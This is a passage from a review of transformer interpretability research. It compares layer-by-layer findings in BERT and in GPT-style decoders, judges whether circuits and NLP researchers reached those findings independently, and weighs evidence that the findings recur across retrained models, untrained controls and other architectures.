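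Attention heads apparently store some of the knowledge too. In 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's weights, translated into vocabulary tokens, linked the subject to the answer. This complicates the idea that feed-forward layers store the model's knowledge and attention only moves it.

### Deleting and swapping layers

If each layer of a decoder depended on the completed processing of the layer below, removing or reordering layers should ruin the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models by skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, without retraining.

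The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers lost less. The exception was deleting the first layer, which made the models spread their probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but did little harm in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues had already found that deleting any single layer other than the first barely raised perplexity.

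In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. A short calculation suggests why. Let neighbouring layers add $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ to the stream, and approximate the effect of one on the other with the Jacobians $J_f$ and $J_g$. The normal result is

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big) \approx x + f(x) + g(x) + J_g f(x)$$

Swapping the layers, or deleting $f$, then changes the result by

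$$\text{swap: } J_f\, g(x) - J_g f(x), \qquad \text{deletion: } -f(x) - J_g f(x)$$

If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, swapping them changes almost nothing, while deletion still removes all of $f(x)$. Neighbouring middle layers thus seem to work largely in parallel. This rules out a strict pipeline with one step per layer, but a sequence of stages that each cover many layers could still work after such small changes in order.

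### Four stages in a decoder

Lad and colleagues proposed such a sequence, based on 11 models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and Microsoft's Phi series of small models.

1. In detokenisation, early layers combine the pieces of a word or name. Heads in these layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do.
2. In feature engineering, the model builds up information about the text but makes little progress towards a particular next token.
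3. In prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway up, many neurons jointly turn this information into candidates for the next token.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove unlikely candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

A 2022 Anthropic paper on softmax linear units had already suggested that early layers assemble words from tokens, a process called detokenisation, and that late layers do the reverse. Lad and colleagues found that the local attention occurs in the early layers of all the models they compared, and they gave an example of a word-joining head in Pythia-2.8B. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why removing it is so damaging.

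For the two later stages, Lad and colleagues sorted neurons by the scores that their output weights give to tokens. In their terms, a prediction neuron gives a few tokens extremely high scores, and a suppression neuron gives a few tokens extremely low ones. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the model and were most common about 85 per cent of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. The logit lens's distribution began to approach the final output quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons became common.

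These curves rise and fall together, but Lad and colleagues did not remove the neurons to see whether the stages disappear. In a smaller test, probes trained on several such neurons were better at predicting whether a word would end in "-ing" than probes trained on one. This fits the idea that the model combines the neurons' outputs to make its prediction, though almost any probe does better with more inputs. The name of the last stage does not suit every model, because the predictions of some Pythia models became less certain in the final layers.

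Support for the second stage comes mainly from other researchers' probing, patching and editing experiments. Lad and colleagues add that predictions read with the logit lens get little closer to the model's final output during this stage, but this could also happen because the lens cannot read those layers. They warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token may follow a different path.

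### Matching the two sequences

| Encoder models | Decoder models | Support for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to neighbours and join word pieces | Detokenisation | Good |
| Parts of speech and parsing before meaning | Feature engineering | Partial |
| Types of names | Enrichment of the subject | Weak |
| Coreference in higher layers | Extraction of the attribute | Mainly a similar description |
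| Recovery of the masked word | Prediction ensembling | Good for the outcome, untested for the mechanism |
| No established counterpart | Residual sharpening | None |

Similar measurements support the match in the lowest layers. Most of BERT's previous-token and next-token heads are in its lower half, and attention in decoders is most local in the early layers. Word-joining heads occur in both translation encoders and decoders. Part-of-speech tagging is a poorer match for detokenisation, because a model could assemble "Mennea" from its pieces without working out that it is a noun.

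Both literatures describe a move from simple features to abstract ones in the middle layers. The memory keys in a 16-layer decoder respond more to fixed strings of words in the lower layers and to topics in the upper ones. But Lad and colleagues took the progression from syntax to meaning from earlier work and did not test it, so the stage they describe does not independently confirm the BERT result. The 2026 geometric study gives more direct evidence, but it only partly confirms that result.

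The "toronto" example shows why the middle stages cannot match exactly between BERT and a decoder. BERT can change its interpretation of "toronto" after information from "playoffs" reaches that position. In a decoder, the vector at "toronto" never receives information from later words. The decoder can still represent Toronto as a team, but only at a later position. A probe that reads only the vector at "toronto" would miss this correction, so the decoder would seem to lack a stage that BERT has.

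Labelling names and enriching a subject both add information about a name, but the two studies measured them differently. Tenney and colleagues trained a probe to choose between a few types, such as person and organisation. Geva and colleagues counted words associated with the subject, without training a probe, and found which layers supplied them. One could run both tests on the same model, but neither group did.

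Coreference and attribute extraction both connect distant positions fairly late in the network, but there is little other reason to think they share a mechanism. A coreference probe may succeed because the two mentions have similar vectors, even if no attention head moved information between them. Interventions support the attribute extraction result in decoders, but they were run on prompts with one subject and one missing fact.

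The best evidence that the two kinds of model end their processing similarly is Voita and colleagues' comparison, because its models differed only in their training objective. Masked-word and next-word models both lost information about the input token and gained information about the token they had to predict. In BERT, these are the same token when nothing has been masked, which is why the information seems to disappear and return. It is an open question whether BERT does this with groups of prediction neurons like those in GPT-2.

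### Depth in larger models

A vector in a decoder has to support the next prediction and supply information to later positions, and these jobs seem to rely on different layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers and measured the effect on everything after them. For the token currently being predicted, skipping nearly any layer affected the prediction, although layers in the second half depended little on one another. For later tokens, skipping layers in the second half had minimal effect. The upper layers thus mostly refine the current prediction, as Voita and colleagues' results suggested they would in a next-word model.

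This fits the account of fact recall if roughly the lower half of the layers stores most of the information that later positions use. The heads that extract an attribute are in the upper layers, but they act at the position where the model makes its prediction.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers doing more than refinement stays about the same as models grow. If that holds generally, deeper models have longer stages rather than additional steps, and a layer's relative depth is a better guide to what it does than its number.

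*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes processing across the layers as guessing and then refining. In early layers, the top-ranked tokens are mostly very common words, which the model replaces as it takes in more context. On multiple-choice questions, models identified the possible answers in the first half of the network and settled on one in the second half. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest.

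The early predictions may partly result from the lens used to read them, since a lens may rank common tokens highly whatever the text. A common word at the top of such a list could therefore be the lens's default rather than the model's prediction. This problem affects the multiple-choice result less, because "the" is not one of the options.

Questions that need an intermediate answer provide better evidence of order, because one step has to use the result of another. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied such questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to the output. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then arrives at Austin. The researchers used the graphs to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing the features, including the one for Texas.

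Arora and colleagues found neurons for the same step from city to state in Llama 3.1 8B. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping hidden concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping answers. These results don't imply that geography or arithmetic happens in a particular layer. The model has to identify the state before its capital, but the layer where it does so can differ between prompts, much as the layer where BERT resolves a pronoun depends on how far away the name is.

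## How independent the discoveries were

Related-work sections, reference lists and acknowledgements contain a good deal of evidence about whether one group learned of a finding from the other. They clearly support independent discovery in only one case, the finding that a decoder's intermediate layers can be read as vocabulary tokens. In most of the other pairs, the circuits researchers either knew the NLP work and extended it, or left too little evidence to tell.

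### Unaware, acknowledged or derived

When a finding was reached twice, the later researchers may not have known about the earlier work. They may have reached the finding independently, then learned of the earlier work and acknowledged it when they published. Or they may have reached it by repeating or extending the earlier work.

An explicit credit is good evidence that authors knew a work, but a bare citation does not show whether they read it before or after getting their own result. A missing citation is weaker evidence that they did not know the work, because authors forget things and may not think a blog post needs citing. Labels in later papers do not show whether findings were independent. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), for example, cites the 2019 study of BERT's attention as mechanistic interpretability, a term that dates only from 2020.

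| Finding | Grade of the later result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to a neighbouring token | Derived | Elhage and colleagues credit earlier studies of heads |
| Heads that follow grammar or reference | Derived in method | The GPT-2 study adapts a technique from NLP |
| Heavy attention to tokens without content | Acknowledged for the length measure, unsettled for the observation | Elhage and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues |
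| Intermediate layers readable as vocabulary tokens | Unaware | An explicit statement on one side, no citation on the other |
| Feed-forward layers as memories | Unsettled | No credit, but some opportunity to know |
| Single neurons with a recognisable role | Unsettled | Similar aims and tests only |
| Neurons that respond to unrelated things | Unsettled | Similar dates, later personal contact |
| An order of processing across layers | Unaware in 2020, partly derived in 2024 | No mention of earlier work in 2020, open borrowing in 2024 |

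### The logit lens

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* as an observation "which I have not seen made elsewhere". Later that year, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream of their Wikipedia model into the vocabulary at every layer to see how early its final prediction emerged. This is the same operation as the logit lens, apart from normalisation. The September 2021 version of their paper does not cite the post.

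The discussion in Geva and colleagues' paper is better evidence of independence than the missing citation. The memory values in their model's lower layers did not match the next word, and they suspected that those layers might use different coordinates from the upper ones. They called their own assumption of a single space naive and left the matter to future work. In the post, nostalgebraist had already discussed why layers might share coordinates, so researchers who knew it would probably have mentioned it there.

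In their 2022 follow-up, Geva and colleagues credited the projection to their own earlier paper and again did not cite the post. This omission is weaker evidence than the first that they didn't know about the post, because the follow-up cites Elhage and colleagues, who describe the logit lens and name its inventor. But Geva and colleagues had been using the method since 2020, so what they knew in 2022 doesn't change the grade.

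Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2022 follow-up when they discuss the logit lens, which makes the NLP version seem to have come two years later. The 2020 paper is the better comparison because it and the logit lens appeared within months of each other.

The two discoveries still had common sources. Every language model has an output matrix, and researchers already thought of layers as refining a guess. nostalgebraist mentioned the Universal Transformer, an earlier model that people had described in this way. This made it easy to think of applying the output matrix to intermediate layers.

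Later circuits work was not independent of the post. Elhage and colleagues credited it and said their own approach started from a similar observation.

### Attention heads

The circuits researchers acknowledged that their work on heads that attend to neighbouring tokens drew on earlier research. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had followed and benefited from earlier papers on attention heads, and referred readers to Rogers and colleagues' review for the rest of the BERT literature. They also mentioned that Cordonnier and colleagues had found heads that attend to fixed relative positions in image models. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues referred back to this discussion and cited three 2019 studies of attention heads, including heads in BERT and translation models.

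Finding a previous-token head in a two-layer model replicated an earlier result in a new setting. Explaining how an induction head uses the previous-token head's output extended that result, and the NLP studies had no counterpart to this explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the work on induction heads as moving beyond earlier studies of individual heads to interpret how pairs of heads interact.

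Some of the mathematics behind this explanation was also already known. Elhage and colleagues had expanded a transformer's output into a sum over paths through its heads, and they noted that Dong and colleagues had derived the same structure while studying what attention networks can express. Where they knew of no earlier paper, they assumed that specialists already knew the mathematics. They saw their contribution as using it to work out what a trained model computes.

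Nothing in these documents shows that Wang and colleagues modelled their GPT-2 circuit on BERT's coreference head, and the two are quite different. However, Olah listed the circuit among the follow-up research in a 2023 update to Elhage and colleagues' article. The circuit was a new result, but Wang and colleagues found it using path patching, a variant of activation patching, which Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to 2020 papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues.

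The clearest independent discoveries of specialised heads were both within NLP. In May 2019, Voita and colleagues reported positional and grammatical heads in translation models. Clark and colleagues, who found both kinds in BERT, described that study as concurrent with their own. The two groups used different models and different criteria.

### Attention to tokens without content

Elhage and colleagues' measure of attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector, is the best example of an acknowledged result. They wrote that Kobayashi and colleagues had "also recently introduced" the approach. The word "also" and a difference in the formulas suggest, but don't prove, that Elhage and colleagues reached it separately. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the vector's length after applying the output matrix, and researchers who had taken the measure from their paper would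 probably have kept that step.

The underlying observation was less independent. At the 2019 BlackboxNLP workshop, Clark and colleagues published their no-op explanation of attention to [SEP], and Vig and Belinkov presented their study of GPT-2, which described "null attention" to the first token. NLP researchers had therefore described the pattern in both encoder and decoder models by the summer of 2019. Elhage and colleagues already knew the literature on BERT's heads when they remarked two years later that heads use some tokens as a resting position. They may have noticed the pattern in their own plots, but one can't assume they did so independently.

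Xiao and colleagues, who presented BERT's attention to [SEP] as their own finding in 2023, are more likely to have been unaware of the earlier work. But they were not part of the circuits community, so they would be a third group rediscovering an NLP result.

### Feed-forward layers

Within NLP, the memory interpretation passed from one paper to the next. Geva and colleagues credited Sukhbaatar and colleagues with noticing the similarity between feed-forward layers and memories, and described their own contribution as finding out what the memories store.

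A year later, Elhage and colleagues wrote out nearly the same analysis in an appendix. They presented it as a continuation of the earlier circuits work on image models and did not call the neurons memories or mention the NLP papers. In the 2023 update, Olah summarised what others had since learned about feed-forward layers and named five outside groups, none of which had worked on the memory interpretation. This suggests that the NLP papers had little influence on how these researchers thought about these layers.

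But they could easily have heard of the idea. In May 2021, seven months before their article, a post appeared on LessWrong with the same title as Dai and colleagues' paper, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers". It linked to *interpreting GPT*, so at least one person in the alignment community was connecting the two lines of work. The available documents do not show whether any of the article's authors read the post.

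Even if the two derivations were separate, the coincidence would not be very surprising, because anyone who writes a feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons and multiplies the output weights by the unembedding will get the same expression, whatever the model has learned. NLP researchers made the more informative discovery that many keys and values in a trained model have recognisable patterns, which the circuits researchers could not match in 2021.

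Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on editing facts in GPT models was not an independent discovery from the circuits side. One of its four authors, the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov, had also worked on the 2018 neuron studies, the 2019 study of GPT-2's attention, and Vig and colleagues' 2020 paper on what became activation patching. Circuits researchers who credited activation patching to the 2022 paper were therefore adopting a method from NLP.

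### Neurons

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the early circuits work on image models from saliency methods, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. The first circuits papers therefore grew out of a debate in computer vision, while NLP researchers were looking for neurons that track sentiment or grammar in recurrent networks.

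Both communities described neurons by the inputs that activate them most. This similarity does not show that either borrowed from the other, since both could have taken the method from vision research. Geva and colleagues, who applied the method to memory keys, cited a 2009 vision paper by Erhan and colleagues as a precedent.

The studies of recurring neurons, by Bau and colleagues in 2018 and Gurnee and colleagues in 2024, are even more alike. Saphra and Wiegreffe say only that the circuits community has largely pursued goals similar to those of the earlier neuron studies. Six years was long enough for the first study to influence the second, but that doesn't show that it did, so whether the two findings were independent remains unsettled.

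The dates are closer for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Olah's group described them in an image model in 2020, Mu and Andreas published on the subject the same year, and Bolukbasi and colleagues reported their misleading BERT neurons in 2021. Martin Wattenberg was one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, and that December Elhage and colleagues thanked him for correspondence that had "greatly clarified" their thinking. The first observations may well have been independent, but by the end of 2021 members of the two groups were in contact.

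### The order of layers

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist also gave an early account of how predictions change across layers, from nonsense to words of the right part of speech and then to better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes absent. This order resembles what NLP researchers had found with probes, but the post does not mention their work and describes other research on transformer internals as mostly about attention. That description leaves out two studies from 2019, Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT and the comparison of training objectives by Voita, Sennrich and Titov.

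The second omission is especially significant because nostalgebraist explained the disappearance of GPT-2's input much as Voita, Sennrich and Titov had explained the loss of input information in their next-word model. The 2019 study found a steady loss and the logit lens showed an abrupt one, but nostalgebraist seems to have rediscovered the effect without knowing about the earlier paper.

Lad and colleagues' four stages are partly derived, because the progression from syntax to meaning comes from earlier work.

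### Shared authors and tools

Omer Levy co-wrote Clark and colleagues' study of BERT's attention, the 2019 paper on removing heads, and Geva and colleagues' memory paper. This shared authorship connects several findings in the NLP column but doesn't connect the NLP and circuits communities. The memory paper begins by noting that researchers had studied attention at length and neglected the feed-forward layers, so the earlier attention work at least influenced the choice of subject. On the circuits side, Elhage and colleagues cite Levy in a note on a 2014 result about word embeddings.

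Other people connected the communities. Elhage and colleagues thank Samuel Bowman, among others, for support, comments and conversations, and Bowman co-authored Htut and colleagues' study of grammar heads in BERT. Kevin Ro Wang was first author of the GPT-2 circuit study and co-authored Geva and colleagues' 2022 paper on feed-forward layers. The acknowledgement does not show what Bowman discussed with Elhage and colleagues, but Wang must have known both lines of work. Separate discovery is therefore much easier to believe for results from 2020 than for those from 2022 onwards.

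Both communities studied attention by visualising it, but mostly with different software. Elhage and colleagues traced the study of attention patterns to visualisations by Llion Jones, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, but they built their own plotting library, PySvelte. Clark and colleagues cited Jesse Vig's visualisation tool for BERT and noted that Vig had reported observations without measuring them. Such plots make it easy to spot heads that attend to a neighbouring token or a separator, so two groups could notice the same patterns independently.

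## Whether the shared findings recur across models

When researchers using different methods on different models reach the same result, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method or one model. This holds even if the researchers knew of each other's work, as they did in most of these cases, provided their methods would not go wrong in the same way. Researchers can check this by retraining a model from different random weights, repeating a measurement on an untrained network, changing the training objective or the architecture, and intervening in the model.

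### Agreement and shared errors

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. Researchers must also find out how widely the agreement holds and explain any case where it fails.

Suppose that each of $m$ studies has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and that their errors are independent. The probability that all of them are wrong is $p^m$, which is 0.04 for two studies if $p$ is 0.2. Now suppose there is also a probability $q$ that a shared flaw makes every study wrong. The probability that all are wrong becomes

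$$q + (1-q)\,p^m$$

If $q$ is 0.1, this is 0.136 for two studies and still just over 0.1 for five. More studies of the same kind cannot bring it below $q$.

Wimsatt's example of such a failure is a dozen mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection between whole groups of organisms. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter in nature, although some of the modellers favoured the idea and others doubted it. Then Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. Wade identified five unrealistic assumptions shared among the models, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

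Stegenga and Menon describe independence as a guard against "an error-prone feature shared by the methods". They discuss the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of microscopes that rely on unrelated physics and so are unlikely to produce the same false image. By that standard, attention plots of BERT and GPT-2 offer little independence, because they apply the same method to two models.

### Other possible causes of agreement

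Some of the agreement follows from the transformer's design. Whatever a model learns in training, a feed-forward layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, attention weights add up to one, and the final logits are a sum of contributions from heads and layers. Only findings that could have turned out otherwise, such as which texts activate a neuron, are evidence about what training does.

The models also learned from similar text, much of it English. If keeping track of the previous word helps a model predict English, previous-token heads may reflect the language as much as the transformer. Some evidence suggests that English alone is not the cause. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. The neurons that Bau and colleagues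 studied recurred in translation models with different training documents and output languages. But all languages share some properties, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of language in general from those of the architecture.

Both communities rely on a few instruments: lists of the texts that most activate a neuron, projections into the vocabulary, and ablations. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace every signal from outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that the circuit's components then receive inputs they would not normally get. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better standard score also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits that automated methods had found in language models, the one with the better score reproduced the answers less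 well in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs.

The score's reliability also depended on the replacement signals. Geng and colleagues edited a published circuit for choosing a later year and compared the edited versions. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Their own measure of which circuit is better also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it may share some of the flaw. On that measure, GPT-2's indirect-object circuit matched the full model's answer on 99 per cent of new prompts.

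Agreement can also come from a habit of reporting striking examples. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, found that a few sentences with very high scores can give a BERT head a role that it does not reliably have. They proposed one score for every role. If $S(t)$ is the set of tokens that a head with the role should attend to from token $t$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, the score is

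$$\beta(t) = \frac{\text{average attention to the tokens in } S(t)}{1/n}$$

A head that attends equally to everything, as an untrained head roughly does, scores 1 for every role. If a head scores 2 on nine sentences and 14 on a tenth, its average is 3.2, which passes a threshold of 3 even though nine of the ten scores fall below it. Pande and colleagues show a real head whose average passes this threshold but is not statistically significantly above 3.

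Searching for the best match among thousands of neurons has a similar problem, because some will correlate well by chance. When Gurnee and colleagues compared retrained GPT-2 models, they also mixed the other model's neurons at random and searched for the best match there. They subtracted the second correlation from the first:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

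Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons. The low share of neurons that recur in GPT-2 was calculated after this correction.

### Untrained networks

A measurement that gives the same result on random weights doesn't show what the model has learned. Measurements of specialised attention heads generally do change when the weights are random. Htut and colleagues found that the best head for direct objects was far less accurate in a random network than in BERT. Clark and colleagues' parser was 77 per cent accurate with attention from trained BERT, but 30 per cent accurate with attention from a BERT that kept its trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere.

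*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) examined how much information about a sentence's syntax tree an attention mechanism could extract from a model's vectors. It could extract most of the information from the vectors of trained models, but not from those of randomly initialised ones.

Controls on the weights give an even clearer difference. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) tested whether the product of a head's value and output matrices links words in some relation, such as countries and their capitals. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads counted as relation heads, but only 5 did when random matrices with the same average and spread replaced the products. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, none of the random matrices met the test.

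The evidence that findings about neurons and features recur is weaker, because descriptions of what activates a unit can look convincing even when the unit has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from example texts, then used the description to judge which marked words activated it. In the largest model, features from random and trained networks scored about equally well. The scores fell almost to chance only when a token received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

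Random weights apparently preserve enough of a token's identity for an autoencoder to find it. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe and may be present before any training. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "river" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words scores 3. In the trained models, this spread increased from layer to layer, while features in the random models still responded to only one or a few tokens. So features need training to become more abstract with depth, but they can have a good description without it.

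This result weakens some of the evidence for feed-forward memories. A random network might also contain keys like Geva and colleagues' lower-layer ones, which responded to texts ending in one particular word. Their upper-layer keys, which responded to topics, are less likely to be an artefact. The memory values were also compared directly with random vectors, which produced far fewer recognisable concepts.

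*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer contrast for the coordinates of a model's own vectors. In untrained Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 candidate features passed the study's threshold, although 11 did in an untrained Mistral model. A separate search without labels could return up to 200 features per model, but it found only one across the three untrained models, and that feature combined unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". Autoencoders probably find more in random vectors than a search limited to existing coordinates because they can use any direction to detect traces of individual tokens.

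### Retraining from other starting weights

A model's final weights depend on its random starting weights and on the order of its training texts, but most published work on BERT used a few released models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out that results from one model may not hold for others trained the same way. They trained 25 new BERTs that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training texts. On most benchmarks the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Some of these gaps may come from small differences in the training setup.

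A separate project released ten retrained GPT-2 models in the same year. Gurnee and colleagues used them, five in each of two sizes, to compare neurons.

Trott tested previous-token heads on Pythia, which has nine versions of each model size, trained from different starting weights. For each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, Trott measured how much attention the strongest such head gave to the previous token at 16 points in training. In all 36 models, this attention rose sharply after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. The timing is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' models, where induction heads, which need the output of previous-token heads, formed slightly later.

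The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 from some starting points and in layer 4 from others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they do the same job in every model.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all heads instead of choosing one kind. They tested 26 configurations of GPT-style models, training 50 copies of each of the smaller ones and five of each with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. For every head, they found the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention was most similar on 100 prompts, then averaged this similarity over the other copies:

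$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

Here $A_i^m(p)$ is the table of attention weights of head $i$ in copy $m$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ is the number of copies. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose. Longer prompts lowered stability. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights more consistently than ordinary Adam, raised stability in the deeper models and barely changed how well they predicted text.

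High stability on this measure is weak evidence that heads have learned the same role. Two untrained heads that spread their attention evenly would match almost perfectly. Heads in the early and late layers were also more alike, which makes a close match easier to find. Low stability in the middle layers is more informative, because it means that even the most similar head in another copy often attends differently. Bali and colleagues also found signs that unstable heads matter more to the model in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

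Depth is more consistent across models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern for neurons. These results are good evidence that layers specialise by depth, but they do not show that layers follow the order of a linguistic pipeline.

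### Other sizes, objectives and architectures

Trott found that larger Pythia models developed previous-token attention somewhat earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), specialised heads for two more complex tasks, predicting indirect objects and choosing a larger number, also appear in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training text. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that help interpret ambiguous words developed at similar points in training in the smallest and largest of these Pythia models.

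The middle layers can't be read as reliably. The logit lens fails on several decoders of similar design, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on the smallest GPT-2. Part of this finding therefore depends on the model and the lens.

The comparison by Voita, Sennrich and Titov showed that the training objective matters most in the upper layers. Models trained with every objective discussed so far have heads that attend to the previous token, and they also attend heavily to tokens without content. Heads that attend to the next token cannot exist in a decoder, so their absence there is not evidence against the finding.

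Other architectures are a harder test, because many have no attention heads. Recurrent networks do have neurons, and the two number units in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM play a similar role to the verb-agreement neurons in Llama, though the mechanisms differ.

Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. ROME can also edit facts in Mamba's matrices, which weakens the case that successful editing reveals something special about feed-forward layers.

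Michaelov and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent design) from six random starting points each. They found that the models' behaviour went through similar phases during training. Similar behaviour could still come from different internal mechanisms, so the comparison does not settle whether the findings about heads and layers carry over.

Attention sinks almost disappear when attention weights don't have to add up to one. Wimsatt asks researchers to explain cases where a finding breaks down, and the no-op account explains this case and had predicted it.

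### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different neural networks. Their evidence came from vision models, several of which contained neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect changes between fine and coarse texture. They suggested that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models separately.

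*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, makes a similar point about language models. Work on small models may carry over to large ones if the hypothesis is true, but may otherwise be wasted. Many circuits studies started with small models, so they depend on at least part of the hypothesis being true.

Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about similarity across models. The weak claim is that models use similar algorithms, and the strong claim is that their internal representations also approach a common form. The researchers consider the weak claim better supported, because attention patterns and circuits recur across models. The evidence for the strong claim comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

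Small networks provide a test, because researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. The learned circuits all belonged to one family that the researchers could describe mathematically, but the starting weights affected which members of the family a network learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) takes this as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

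Modular addition is a problem even for the weak version. In this task numbers wrap around, as the hours do on a clock, where 8 plus 6 is 2. A network can represent a number $a$ by an angle $\theta_a$ on a circle. It then has at least two ways to add. It can multiply coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

or it can add the two points as vectors:

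$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

With the second method, doubling the angle of the resulting vector gives the angle of the sum. The method fails for opposite points, such as 3 and 9, because they cancel, so the network also has to represent the numbers on other circles. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the two methods the clock and pizza algorithms and showed that networks can learn either. Both give the right answer, so behavioural tests alone might not distinguish them. Induction is similarly ambiguous in language models, since GPT-2 seems to have a second way to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

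Some apparent differences between models depend on how one compares them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different starting weights learn the same features up to a rotation. This fits what is known about the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. Bali and colleagues found the stream more stable than the attention heads, using a measure that ignores rotations. If each row of $X$ is the vector at one token, the measure is based on $XX^\top$, the dot products between all pairs of rows. Applying a rotation $R$ leaves these unchanged:

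$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

They measured the heads' stability by a different method, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

Rotation can't explain why so few feed-forward neurons recur across models, because the nonlinearity fixes their coordinates. Models could still represent the same concepts with different combinations of neurons, a possibility that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* also raises.

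### Six findings and five tests

In the table, "passed" means the main pattern recurred or survived the control, and "mixed" means it did so only partly or that results conflict across studies. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far included the test, though others may have. For untrained networks, "passed" means the pattern was absent or much weaker before training.

| Finding | Other starting weights | Other objectives | Other architectures | Untrained control | Intervention |
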